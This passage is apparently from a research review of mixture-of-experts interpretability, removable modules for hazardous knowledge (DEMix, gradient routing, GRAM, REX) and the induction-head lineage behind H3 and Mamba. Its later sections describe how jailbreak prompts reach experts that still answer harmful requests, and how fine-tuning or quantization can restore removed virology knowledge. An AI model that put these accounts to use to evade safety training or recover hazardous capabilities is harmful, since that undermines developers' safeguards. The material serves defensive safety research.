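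Wang and colleagues conclude that experts are at least as hard to understand as hidden states. The arithmetic alone does not support such a strong claim. A thermometer's reading depends on the motion of all the air molecules around it but is far easier to understand than that motion. Similarly, a router discards most of the hidden state, and the part it uses might be simpler than the whole.

### Experts with several unrelated subjects

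*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to separate hidden states into features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. In layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, these features predicted the router's choices with an average F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.30 for a method that used only the token itself. Routing is therefore partly predictable from concepts, but not from just a few of them, since the score fell to 0.19 when the researchers kept only the strongest feature for each token.

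They then asked whether an expert's features belonged together. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted when it would run, had a language model describe them, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert with one subject should have all 20 in one cluster. If the features were random and the clusters equal in size, the expected number of clusters would be

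50 × (1 − (49/50)^20) ≈ 16.6

The average was 11.3 in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in the last layer of OLMoE. Experts are more coherent than random collections, but only about a third of the way from random to a single cluster. One expert in gpt-oss-20b responds to bruises and other injuries, electronic components, the endings of brand names, and punctuation in code. Another responds to both instructions in the C programming language and herbs and spices.

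Requiring an expert's features to fall in a single cluster is strict, since a medical expert might reasonably have features for anatomy, diseases and surgery in three different clusters. The method also assigned each feature to at most one expert, which could have left some experts with less suitable features. But neither objection explains why the method assigned features for injuries and electronic components to the same expert.

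Lasy and colleagues offer two explanations. The first comes from superposition. Texts about injuries and about electronics rarely occur together, so one expert can handle both with little interference. The second is load balancing. If a training batch contains mostly medical text, the penalty for uneven work pushes the router to spread that text over many experts, so none can specialize in medicine. This effect would be strongest with small batches. OLMoE's batches contained 4 million tokens, so load balancing is a weaker explanation there, unless the engineers applied the penalty to smaller parts of each batch.

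When the Mixtral analysis was repeated with gpt-oss-20b and 16 sources from the Pile, a few experts received a highly disproportionate amount of computer code or ArXiv papers. Most experts received text from each source roughly in proportion to its share of the collection.

### A harder test for descriptions

If an expert has several functions, a description based on the passages where it activates most strongly will leave some out. RouterInterp instead groups examples by feature. For each of 45 features, it shows a language model passages where the feature is active, including some where the expert runs and some where it does not. The language model combines these into one description of the expert.

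Lasy and colleagues scored each description by giving another language model 15 passages in which the expert ran and 85 in which it did not, and asking which ones fit the description. The table shows the average F1.

| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicting that the expert runs | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| List of the expert's most common tokens | 0.299 | 0.342 |
| Method of Herbst and colleagues | 0.383 | 0.305 |
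| RouterInterp | 0.492 | 0.602 |

Raising the score from 0.30 to 0.49 is a clear improvement, but the score is still not high. With one version of the method, only 47% of the descriptions' predictions that a gpt-oss-20b expert would run were correct. The descriptions are also much longer than a sentence. They would give a reader a partial list of an expert's functions, with many mistakes about when the expert performs them.

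The method of Herbst and colleagues did far worse here than in their own study, and 19% of its descriptions of OLMoE experts scored zero, but the two tests differ in several ways. Herbst and colleagues used equal numbers of positive and negative passages, so always answering "yes" would score 0.67. They took the positive passages from where the expert responded most strongly, and their judge accepted a rough match. Their descriptions were also meant to explain what an expert contributes, while the later test concerns when the router selects it.

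### Clear neurons inside mixed experts

An expert can handle unrelated subjects even if each of its neurons responds to only one. Suppose that one neuron responds only to injuries and another only to diodes, and the router sends both subjects to the expert that contains them. A probe would find two monosemantic neurons, but a description of the expert would have to include two unrelated subjects. The toy models give a reason to expect this. Concepts compete for space only with others in the same expert, so a model benefits from grouping concepts that rarely occur together.

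The neuron results of Herbst and colleagues and the routing results of Lasy and colleagues could therefore both be true. Lasy and colleagues also partly agree with Wang and colleagues, since their features are components of the hidden state. The 2026 papers conflict over the step from neurons to experts. Herbst and colleagues argued that an expert should have a coherent function if its neurons are clear and the router sends it related text, but Lasy and colleagues' evidence contradicts the second condition.

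The evidence doesn't completely rule out task experts. An expert that closes brackets in LaTeX, legal citations and computer code performs one operation, but a method that groups features by subject might count it as three. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts bring together inputs that need similar processing. Until someone tests this, the evidence favours treating an expert as doing several jobs. A description of only an expert's strongest activity may therefore omit the activity an auditor is looking for.

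Some evidence for subject specialists also fits this view. Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, report finding such specialists in ten models with between 3.8 and 120 billion parameters, and use them to improve the models' performance without further training. Other researchers have removed half of a model's experts while keeping most of its ability to write code. Lasy and colleagues reply that such results show which experts take part in a task, but that those experts may do other things too.

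### Models designed for readable experts

If ordinary training produces mixed experts, developers could change the design. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, made the experts as small as possible. Each of their 8,192 experts adds

w × u × s(d · h)

to the token's representation. Here h is that representation, d is the direction the expert reads, u is the direction it writes, s is a simple nonlinear function and w is the router's weight. The router places tokens and experts in the same 64-dimensional space and picks the nearest experts, so a researcher can see which experts are close to each other.

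The design guarantees only that each of these experts, which Ternovtsii and Bilak call "monosemantic by construction", writes in a single direction, and that direction can still promote several unrelated groups of words. When Ternovtsii and Bilak inspected the ten words each expert promoted most, about 15% of the experts had a single clear subject. Another 65% were moderately polysemantic, and most of the rest handled very common tokens or turned one kind of word into another.

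Blocking one of the clear experts, which promoted place names, lowered the probability of geographical words by 23% on suitable prompts, while blocking a random expert had no effect. Blocking experts for numbers and for linking words such as "moreover" changed almost nothing, because the router rarely selected them on the test prompts. Ordinary routers allowed similar control, so the main advantage of the geometric design is that it makes the right experts easier to find. The model has at most 84 million parameters and was trained only on Wikipedia articles, so these results may not hold for a large chat model.

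Developers can also make specialization part of the training objective. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) compares ordinary training with training that adds a penalty for failing to send each task to its own expert. Ordinary training spread the tasks over many experts, with or without load balancing. With the penalty, each task went mostly to one expert, and accuracy stayed about the same. To use the penalty, developers must decide in advance what the tasks are, as they must if they want an expert they can later remove.

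## Experts and modules that hold dangerous knowledge and can be removed

If a model kept everything it had learned about virology in one part, a developer could delete that part before releasing the model, or switch it on only for approved laboratories. Rounding a model's weights can undo an unlearning edit, but it can't restore weights that have been deleted.

The experts in an MoE model rarely specialize in one subject, so a developer can't simply find the virology expert and delete it. Several groups have tried to create a part that can be deleted this way by controlling which text updates which weights.

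### Experts for known kinds of text

In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) gave each layer of a language model eight experts, one for each of eight kinds of text, such as court opinions, medical papers and Reddit comments. During training, a document's source decides which expert processes it, so the model needs no learned router. The design was mainly meant to improve predictions and make training more efficient. Each group of chips handles one kind of text and shares updates to its expert only within the group, which raised the largest model's speed from 51 to 55 trillion operations per second per chip.

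The design also lets a developer switch off an expert, for example one that learned from hateful text. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues compared a model with one expert switched off to a model trained from scratch without the kind of text that expert had learned from. On court opinions, perplexity was 8.9 with every expert on, 20.9 with the legal expert off, and 22.7 in the model trained without court opinions. The averages over all eight kinds of text were 18.2, 28.5 and 30.6, so switching off an expert raised perplexity about 83% as much as leaving out the text.

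The remaining difference probably comes from the attention layers and the token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the input), which are trained on every document. Gururangan and colleagues warn that removing an expert does not guarantee that the model has forgotten the text, because these weights are shared.

### Controlling where a model learns

In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) let the whole model process every text but control which parts learn from it. Training calculates gradients by working backwards from the loss, and gradient routing multiplies them by a factor α on chosen connections:

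g(v) = Σ α(v, u) × g(u) × ∂u/∂v

Here g(v) is the gradient at unit v, and the sum runs over the units u that v feeds into. If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. If α is 0 on a connection, no gradient from that text passes back through it, but the connection still works when the model makes predictions.

Cloud and colleagues remove a capability by adding neurons to some layers, steering what the model learns from unwanted text into those neurons, and deleting them after training. They tested this method, called gradient routing, on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, where the unwanted stories were the 20% that mentioned forests or trees. When only some of these stories were labelled, gradient routing removed more of the unwanted capability than filtering, which means training a new model without the labelled stories. But it also did more damage to the model's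 performance on other stories.

The DEMix design failed this test unless every forest story had a label, because the expert for ordinary stories learned about forests from the unlabelled ones. Cloud and colleagues think gradient routing avoids this through an effect they call absorption. Training on labelled stories forms neurons about forests in the added part, and these neurons also help to predict unlabelled forest stories. That leaves less error for the rest of the model to correct, so it learns less about forests. DEMix doesn't get this benefit because its forest expert never runs on unlabelled stories.

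They also tried this on a 0.7-billion-parameter model, steering learning from 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "genome", into 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting these neurons at first hurt ordinary web text more than virology, raising the loss by 1.94 on web text and 1.69 on virology. Brief training on web text repaired most of the general damage. After further training on two biology examples, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on virology and 0.03 above it on web text. Perplexity therefore rose by about 20% on virology and 3% on web text, so the removal was selective but modest.

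### Coping with missing labels

Filtering depends on good labels, which are hard to get. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, cite a classifier for hazardous biology that finds 98% of the dangerous documents, but only 44% of those it flags are dangerous. A developer who removes everything it flags loses a lot of harmless text, while a less sensitive one would let more dangerous text through.

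Selective gradient masking reserves a small part of the model for unwanted knowledge. On text labelled as unwanted, it calculates all the gradients normally, then sets them to zero for every weight outside the reserved part. Gradient routing instead blocks the signal partway through the calculation, which distorts the gradients of other weights and still lets unwanted text change some weights outside the reserved part. Selective masking also switches off the reserved part on text that is clearly harmless, so the rest of the model learns to work without it. When a text's status is uncertain, the whole model trains on it.

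Shilov and colleagues measured how much unwanted knowledge leaks into the general weights by training models on English and Spanish stories, then trying to remove the Spanish. In one test, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the removal, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens. They call the ratio of the second number to the first leakage, which here is about 0.7%. Filtering has 100% leakage by definition, since the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, but even the largest is tiny by current standards.

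They then tried to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The part reserved for biology had one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer. A classifier gave each article only one topic, so articles on medicine or chemistry could still contain unlabelled biology. At equal performance on general subjects, the resulting model was worse at biology than both a model trained without the biology articles and one trained without the medicine, chemistry and environmental science articles too. Reaching the same general performance as ordinary training took about 5% to 6% more compute.

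Shilov and colleagues also measured how much biology text it took to teach the masked model the subject again. It needed 92 million tokens to match the original, the same as the model with the stricter filter. That is about two thirds of the biology text in the original training data, which contained about 137 million tokens. A model treated with representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which trains a finished model so that its activations on unwanted text move in a random direction, needed only 13 million. These results are good evidence that deletion had removed most of the knowledge instead of hiding it.

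However, these models were too small to test meaningfully for dangerous abilities, so the only evidence is their losses on ordinary biology. Shilov and colleagues also expect that a user could supply the missing information in a prompt, as with a filtered model.

### One model with several removable modules

A developer may want to give virologists one version of a model and security engineers another. Filtering requires a separate model for each. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, aim to provide all the versions from one training run. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small module for each restricted subject next to the large core network in every layer. The layer's output is

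h_out = Σ m_i × E_i(h_in)

where h_in is the input, E_1 is the core and the other E_i are the modules. The switch m_i is 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on.

Labels on the training text determine which parts of the model learn. On virology text, for example, the shared core and the virology module both run. Training always updates the module but only sometimes updates the core. On general text, training always updates the core. A randomly chosen module sometimes runs and learns too, so that the core works well whether modules are on or off. After training, the developer switches off the modules for any subjects that a user should not have access to.

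Roland and colleagues measure the result with a compute ratio:

CR = s(loss of the tested model) / s(final loss of the ordinary model)

Here s gives the number of training steps that an ordinary model, trained on all the text, needed to reach a given loss. Suppose the ordinary model trained for 100,000 steps, reached a virology loss of 2.6 at step 60,000 and finished at 2.5. If a GRAM model with its virology module off also has a virology loss of 2.6, its compute ratio is 0.6.

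A ratio of 60% does not mean the model has 60% of the knowledge. Loss falls slowly late in training, so a small difference in loss can change the ratio a lot. Even a model that was never trained on the subject scores well above zero, because it learns most of the language it needs from other text.

### Removing story topics

The first experiment used 26-million-parameter models and two million children's stories on 48 topics. Roland and colleagues made modules for four of these topics: deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions. They compared GRAM with several alternatives. One trains a model only on the general stories, then adds a LoRA adapter (a small set of extra weights) for each restricted topic. Another, MaxEnt, is an unlearning method that makes a trained model as uncertain as possible about the unwanted text. The table shows compute ratios.

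| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

A ratio of 0.77 counts as successful removal because the filtered models scored 0.78 on topics they had never seen. DEMix did badly at everything because it has no shared core, so each small expert had to learn basic language from its own few stories.

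In one example, the models continued a story in which Samuel wakes to a strange whirring sound. In GRAM's continuation, he meets a small glowing alien when the alien module is on, and finds tiny robots working in the fields when it is off.

GRAM deliberately lets the shared weights, which remain after deletion, learn something from restricted text. How often it does this is a compromise. When Roland and colleagues raised the frequency from never to always, the ratio for kept topics rose from 0.88 to 1.04, but the ratio for removed topics also rose, from 0.69 to 0.89. The table uses 30% of batches, and the main experiment on real text used 50%.

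### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

For a more realistic test, the researchers trained 800-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens on each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. GRAM roughly matched the filtered models on general text, kept subjects and removed subjects. It also resisted fine-tuning much better than MaxEnt.

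LoRA adapters did about as well as GRAM, which weakens the case for GRAM. They are also simpler to understand, since the base model never trains on text labelled as restricted. GRAM did better when several subjects were turned on at once, because the adapters interfered with one another. With four modules, a developer can offer 16 combinations by turning each one on or off.

GRAM's other advantage appeared when half of the training text had no labels. In 400-million-parameter models, its compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. Roland and colleagues suspect that absorption explains this but have not tested it directly. They had to make the modules much smaller to get good results in this setting.

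Roland and colleagues borrowed the modular layout of MoE models for GRAM, but not the learned router that reduces computation by choosing experts for each token. GRAM's full core runs every time, and each active module adds more arithmetic. Its fivefold saving is relative to training five separately filtered models, one with only general knowledge and four that each add one subject. A developer who wants only one restricted model would save nothing, because filtering also takes one training run.

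### Larger models and stronger attackers

Roland and colleagues repeated the test with models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping virology and removing the other subjects. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size. As the models grew, the compute ratio on removed subjects fell for both methods. They suggest that small models mostly learn general language from any text, while larger ones also learn specialist knowledge that a filtered model can't learn from other text.

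The result at 5 billion parameters is less certain. GRAM retained virology knowledge unexpectedly well at that size, which Roland and colleagues attribute to a change in how they combined updates during training. They trained only one model per method at each of the two largest sizes.

Removed subjects also became harder to recover as the models grew, but part of that trend comes from the test. The simulated attacker always had about 0.5 million tokens per subject for fine-tuning, while the original training data grew with the model. The attacker's data therefore equaled about 22% of the original text on a subject for the smallest model and 0.2% for the largest. Shilov and colleagues had allowed up to 92 million tokens of biology for a much smaller model. Roland and colleagues say their test represents a limited attacker, and an attacker with much more data or compute should recover some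 of the capability even from a filtered model.

### Moving knowledge into new experts

GRAM has to be in place from the start of training, but many developers already have a trained MoE model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) presents REX, a method that adds experts to such a model, concentrates hazardous knowledge in those experts and then deletes them.

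REX first counts how often the router picks each expert on hazardous and on general text:

Δ_i = f_i(hazardous) − f_i(general)

Here f_i is the share of tokens that go to expert i. An expert that runs on 30% of hazardous tokens and 28% of general ones has a Δ of 0.02, so it is probably useful for everything. An expert that runs on 10% of hazardous tokens and 1% of general ones has a Δ of 0.09 and is a better candidate. REX copies the eight experts with the highest Δ in each layer and weakens the originals.

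Further training then separates the two kinds of knowledge. General text updates only the original experts, with the new ones switched off, while hazardous text can update only the new ones. The router trains on both kinds of text, with penalties that push hazardous tokens towards the new experts and general tokens away from them. However, in the biology test on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an MoE model with 35 billion parameters, Jin and colleagues kept the new experts' weights fixed. The new experts therefore remained close copies of the originals, and the separation came from changes to the original experts and the router.

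Next, the developer removes the new experts and applies RMU to the remaining ones to suppress leftover hazardous knowledge. The developer then puts the new experts back, fine-tunes the whole model to follow instructions, and removes the new experts again to make the public version. Approved users get the version that includes them.

Unlike GRAM, REX keeps the efficiency mechanism. The Qwen model still runs eight routed experts per token, and each layer of the full version has 264 of them instead of 256.

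### How much deletion contributes

Jin and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons or attacking computers. Deleting the new experts from the processed Qwen model lowered its score on the biology questions, WMDP-Bio, from 80.8% to 32.4%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Its score on MMLU, the broad knowledge test, fell by 2.9 points.

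These figures compare two versions of a model that REX had already changed. Compared with the original Qwen model, WMDP-Bio fell from 83.2% to 32.4% and MMLU from 82.4% to 77.2%, so the full loss in general knowledge was 5.2 points. The table shows the effects of deletion and RMU separately.

| Version of Qwen3.5 | WMDP-Bio (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 82.4 |
| New experts deleted, no RMU | 62.9 | 78.6 |
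| RMU on the original model, no deletion | 41.6 | 81.8 |
| Deletion and RMU | 32.4 | 77.2 |

Before any further fine-tuning, RMU alone lowers the WMDP-Bio score by 41.6 points, and moving and deleting experts lowers it by only another 9.2.

Jin and colleagues take the 48.4-point drop as evidence that the hazardous knowledge is stored in the new experts. But deleting the same experts before the RMU step lowered the score by only 18.9 points, from 81.8% to 62.9%, and RMU did not change those experts. The drop was probably larger after RMU because the new experts let hazardous tokens bypass the weights that RMU disrupted. The 18.9-point drop is therefore a better estimate of what the model loses from removing those experts alone.

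The choice of experts matters. In a similar model, Intern-S2, deleting the new experts lowered WMDP-Bio from 79.4% to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts lowered it only to 78.9%. A harder test would compare the new experts with the original experts that the model uses most for biology, rather than with random ones.

Deletion also removed some legitimate knowledge. On MMLU's biology and health questions, Intern-S2 scored 85.8% after RMU alone and 68.2% after the full method. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that RMU only suppresses hazardous answers, while deletion removes the related knowledge too. Either way, the public model would be less useful to a medical student. Cloud and colleagues call such capabilities entangled, and no choice of modules can fully separate two abilities that depend on the same facts.

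### What survives fine-tuning

The main argument for REX is that further training restores less of the removed knowledge. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned each Qwen model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, leaving out life-science examples. The REX model's score on WMDP-Bio rose from 32.4% to 42.8%. The score for a separately tuned version of RMU, the best competing method before fine-tuning, rose from 44.1% to 78.3%.

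This comparison favours REX because its new experts were in place during fine-tuning and were removed only afterwards. They could absorb hazardous knowledge as it returned, and removing them would then remove that knowledge too. Someone who downloads the public model does not have those experts. When Jin and colleagues deleted the experts before fine-tuning, the fine-tuning raised the model's WMDP-Bio score from 32.4% to 63.0%.

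The original Qwen model scored 84.0% after the same fine-tuning, 41.2 points above the final REX model. RMU accounts for 5.2 points of this gap, moving and deleting the experts accounts for 15.8, and keeping the new experts in place during fine-tuning accounts for 20.2. Deletion is therefore more durable than RMU, but about half of the gap depends on the developer doing the fine-tuning before release.

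The 63.0% result is the closest to what an outsider could achieve, but even that training included no hazardous text, so an attacker with suitable documents would probably recover more. REX did better on cybersecurity, where the Qwen model with its new experts removed reached only 35.9% after fine-tuning, compared with 55.3% for the original.

Quantization could also undo the RMU step. Jin and colleagues report results only at 16-bit precision, so a developer who plans to release a 4-bit version would have to repeat the tests on that version.

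### Training the experts that jailbreaks reach

Developers can't label and delete every kind of dangerous knowledge, so they also train models to refuse harmful requests. In ordinary MoE models, refusal can depend on a few experts, which makes it fragile. The same concentration is useful when a developer wants to delete knowledge.

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, argue that standard safety training can make the problem worse. When training updates the whole model, the router can learn to send jailbreak prompts to experts that already refuse. The model then appears safer, but the experts that used to answer such prompts have hardly changed, and a new jailbreak may still reach them. When Liang and colleagues restored the original routing after this training, most of the safety improvement disappeared.

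Their method, RASA, trains the experts and the router separately. It starts with pairs of prompts that make the same harmful request, one plainly worded and one disguised as a jailbreak. It uses only pairs in which the model refuses the plain version and answers the disguised one. For each expert, it calculates

Δ = P(active | jailbreak) − P(active | plain request)

where P is the share of prompts on which the expert runs. If an expert runs on 40% of the jailbreaks and 10% of the plain requests, its Δ is 0.3. RASA selects the experts above a chosen threshold and trains only those to refuse the jailbreaks. The router stays fixed during this stage, so it can't lower the training loss by sending the prompts elsewhere.

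RASA then freezes the experts and trains the router to treat a jailbreak like the plain request behind it. The training loss is the average over all layers of

KL(p_plain ‖ p_jailbreak)

where each p is the router's average probabilities over the experts for that kind of prompt. KL measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they match. This stage also helps to prevent unnecessary refusals. When Liang and colleagues left it out in one test on OLMoE, the model refused 12 percentage points more of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

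Liang and colleagues' results support their claim that RASA changed the experts themselves, even though changing the router might seem to invite the same shortcut. The selected experts ran about as often after RASA as before it, and the model stayed safe when the researchers restored the original routing.

The RASA paper reports near-perfect resistance to single-message jailbreaks in tests on OLMoE, Mixtral and Qwen3-30B-A3B. It also tests an attack designed specifically against RASA, a kind of test that defensive distillation originally lacked, and the attack rarely succeeded. The safety scores depend on the judgement of another language model, GPT-4o-mini. RASA also needs examples of successful jailbreaks to find the experts it should train, so it may miss experts that only an unfamiliar attack would reach. It defends only against attacks made through prompts, since anyone with the model's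 weights can change the routing or retrain the experts.

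## Induction heads and the design of cheaper architectures

Most of the methods described so far moved from efficiency research to safety research, but the discovery of induction heads moved the other way. Interpretability researchers at Anthropic, who wanted to understand language models to make them safer, found that the models contain induction heads, small mechanisms that copy patterns from earlier in a text. Engineers at Stanford then used this finding to work out what a more efficient kind of model was missing.

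### What an induction head does

An induction head continues a pattern that has already appeared. If a text contains "A B" and later another "A", the head makes the model more likely to predict "B". For example, it raises the probability of "sat" after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat".

Induction takes two attention heads in different layers. The first copies information about each token into the token after it, so in "cat sat ... cat", the representation of "sat" also records that "cat" came just before. The second, the induction head itself, attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one. At the second "cat", it attends to "sat" and raises that word's probability. This works for any pair of tokens, so researchers test for it with a random sequence of tokens repeated twice, which the model cannot have memorized.

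Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named these heads in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a study of attention-only transformers with at most two layers. They compared their work to a programmer trying to recover readable source code from a compiled program. They hoped it would help explain current safety problems and anticipate those of more powerful models.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text better. In-context learning matters for safety because it makes a model's behavior harder to predict after a long context. The researchers measured how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Most of this advantage appeared abruptly, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, just as induction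 heads formed. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the advantage changed too.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" presents strong causal evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in small attention-only models. For large models, the paper rates its evidence as medium and correlational. The engineers who borrowed the idea could use it even if the claim about large models was false, because they needed only a precise example of something useful that attention does well.

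### Why long texts are expensive

Attention compares each token with every token before it, which takes about N²/2 comparisons for a text of N tokens, so doubling the length quadruples the number of comparisons. While generating text, the model must also keep information about every earlier token in memory.

A state-space model instead keeps a summary of fixed size, called the state, and updates it with each token:

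x_i = A x_{i−1} + B u_i

y_i = C x_i + D u_i

Here u_i is the input at position i, x_i is the state, y_i is the output, and A, B, C and D are learned matrices. Each new token takes the same amount of work however long the text is. During training, when the whole text is available, engineers can calculate all the outputs together in time proportional to N log N. State-space models are recurrent, like the models that Nazari and colleagues found easier to quantize when the models' memory gradually fades.

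Early state-space models were limited because they applied the same matrices to every token. Suppose the state is a single number, A is 0.5 and B is 1. Inputs of 4, 0 and 0 then give states of 4, 2 and 1. The 4 fades at the same rate whether it stands for a name the model will need later or for a comma. By 2022 state-space models were among the best for audio and other continuous signals, but they still trailed transformers on language.

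### The tests behind H3

In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used two small tasks to look for the reason, and credited Olsson and colleagues as their inspiration. In the first, a model reads 30 symbols, including a special marker. When the marker appears again at the end, the model must recall the symbol that followed it the first time. In the second, called associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and must answer "2".

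The table shows the percentage accuracy of two-layer models. S4D and Gated State Spaces were existing state-space models, and H3 was the new one.

| Model | Induction head task | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older models lacked two abilities: remembering what came after a particular event, and comparing tokens at different positions. They designed the H3 layer to supply both:

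output = Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)

Q, K and V are three learned versions of the input, as in attention, and ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry. The shift part delays K, so at each token the layer also has access to what came just before. The diagonal part can hold a value for the rest of the text.

The next table shows how the part of a layer that handles the key "a" processes the sequence "a 3 c 4 a". The layer adds V to its store only when the shifted K is 1, and outputs the stored value only when Q is 1.

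| Token | Shifted K (previous token was "a") | V | Stored | Q (this token is "a") | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The delay does roughly what the first attention head does in an induction circuit, and the final multiplication does the matching. Fu and colleagues proved that a layer like this can solve associative recall, but their construction uses a separate head for each key, which is impractical for a real vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens.

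### How well H3 worked

The new layer improved language modelling. Among models with about 125 million parameters, H3 reached a perplexity of 21.0 on web text, compared with 24.9 for S4D, 24.0 for Gated State Spaces and 20.6 for a transformer. A hybrid that kept two attention layers and used H3 for the rest did better than the transformer, at 19.6.

H3 contributed less to that last result than it seems. A hybrid of Gated State Spaces with two attention layers scored 19.8, although Gated State Spaces alone had done little better than guessing on the induction head task. With two attention layers to handle recall, the design of the other layers changed the score by only 0.2 points.

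Fu and colleagues trained hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters. The largest had a perplexity of 5.4 on the Pile, compared with 5.7 for GPT-Neo, a transformer of the same size. A 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid wrote text up to 2.4 times as fast as a similar transformer. Without any attention layers, H3 was much weaker. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the small pure H3 model averaged 40.4%, compared with 50.8% for the GPT-Neo model of the same size and 53.9% for the hybrid.

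*Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu et al., 2023), which shared two authors with H3, explained part of this weakness a year later. It examined tokens that a model could predict by recalling a phrase from earlier in the same text. For example, if a text has already said "Hakuna Matata! It means no worries", a model should be able to finish "Hakuna Matata means no". Such tokens made up only 6.4% of the text but accounted for 82% of the average gap between attention and its more efficient alternatives. On these tokens, an H3 model with 357 million parameters had a perplexity of 4.81, compared with 1.98 for a similar attention model. On all other tokens, the perplexities were close, at 11.00 for H3 and 10.62 for attention.

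H3 scored 99.8% on a recall test but was still poor at recall. The early tests had only one question, always at the end, and used fewer than 50 symbols. Real text requires many recalls, at varying distances and from a large vocabulary. *Zoology* therefore introduced a harder test, multi-query associative recall (MQAR), in which a model must answer several questions about the pairs it has read.

The group also proved why H3 and similar models struggle with the harder test. These models combine tokens using fixed filters, which cannot adjust to how far apart two matching tokens are in a given text, so they need to become wider as texts get longer, while attention does not. Adding a little attention only where the text repeats itself closed 97.4% of the gap.

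### What later models kept

*Mamba* (2023), which Dao co-wrote, dropped the fixed rules. Its state-space layer is selective: the current token helps determine what the layer stores and forgets. On a task that required copying some tokens and ignoring others, H3 scored 57.0%. Putting the selective layer inside H3's design raised this to 99.7%, whereas putting an older state-space layer inside Mamba's design gave only 56.4%, so the improvement came from selection. Mamba also solved the induction head task on texts of about a million tokens after training on texts of 256 tokens.

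The survey *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025) treats H3 as the last and most successful attempt to make a state-space model respond to content while applying the same rules at every position. Mamba's designers kept the test that H3 had passed but replaced the mechanism it used. Another successor, *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023), also cites interpretability research as an inspiration for its test tasks, and extends associative recall to sequences of 131,072 tokens.

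Interpretability researchers have since examined how these models pass or fail. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small models to recall one of 32 pairs drawn from a vocabulary of 8,192. At its best, H3 gave the right answer a probability of only 1.8%. Hyena reached 29.9%, Mamba 90.3% and attention 100%. The efficient model Based, whose designers had used recall tests, reached 98.9%.

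The researchers tested where each model stored a key-value pair by changing the key in the input, which made the answer wrong, and then restoring the original activations at one position at a time. In transformers and Based, restoring them at the value recovered the correct answer, so these models attach the key to its value, as an induction circuit does. This did not work in Mamba, which links the key and value through a short convolution that mixes each token with the few before it. Mamba failed when the researchers shortened the convolution's window so that it no longer included the previous token. H3's shift layer also gives it a short window of recent tokens, so this part of its design arguably outlasted the rest. But a short window is not enough by itself, since Hyena has one too.

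Many recent efficient models use linear attention, which keeps a running total of keys and values instead of comparing each token with every earlier one. Like a state-space model, it has a fixed-size memory. Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear and the Falcon-H1 family, both from 2025 and cited in *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026), combine ordinary attention with layers that need less computation.

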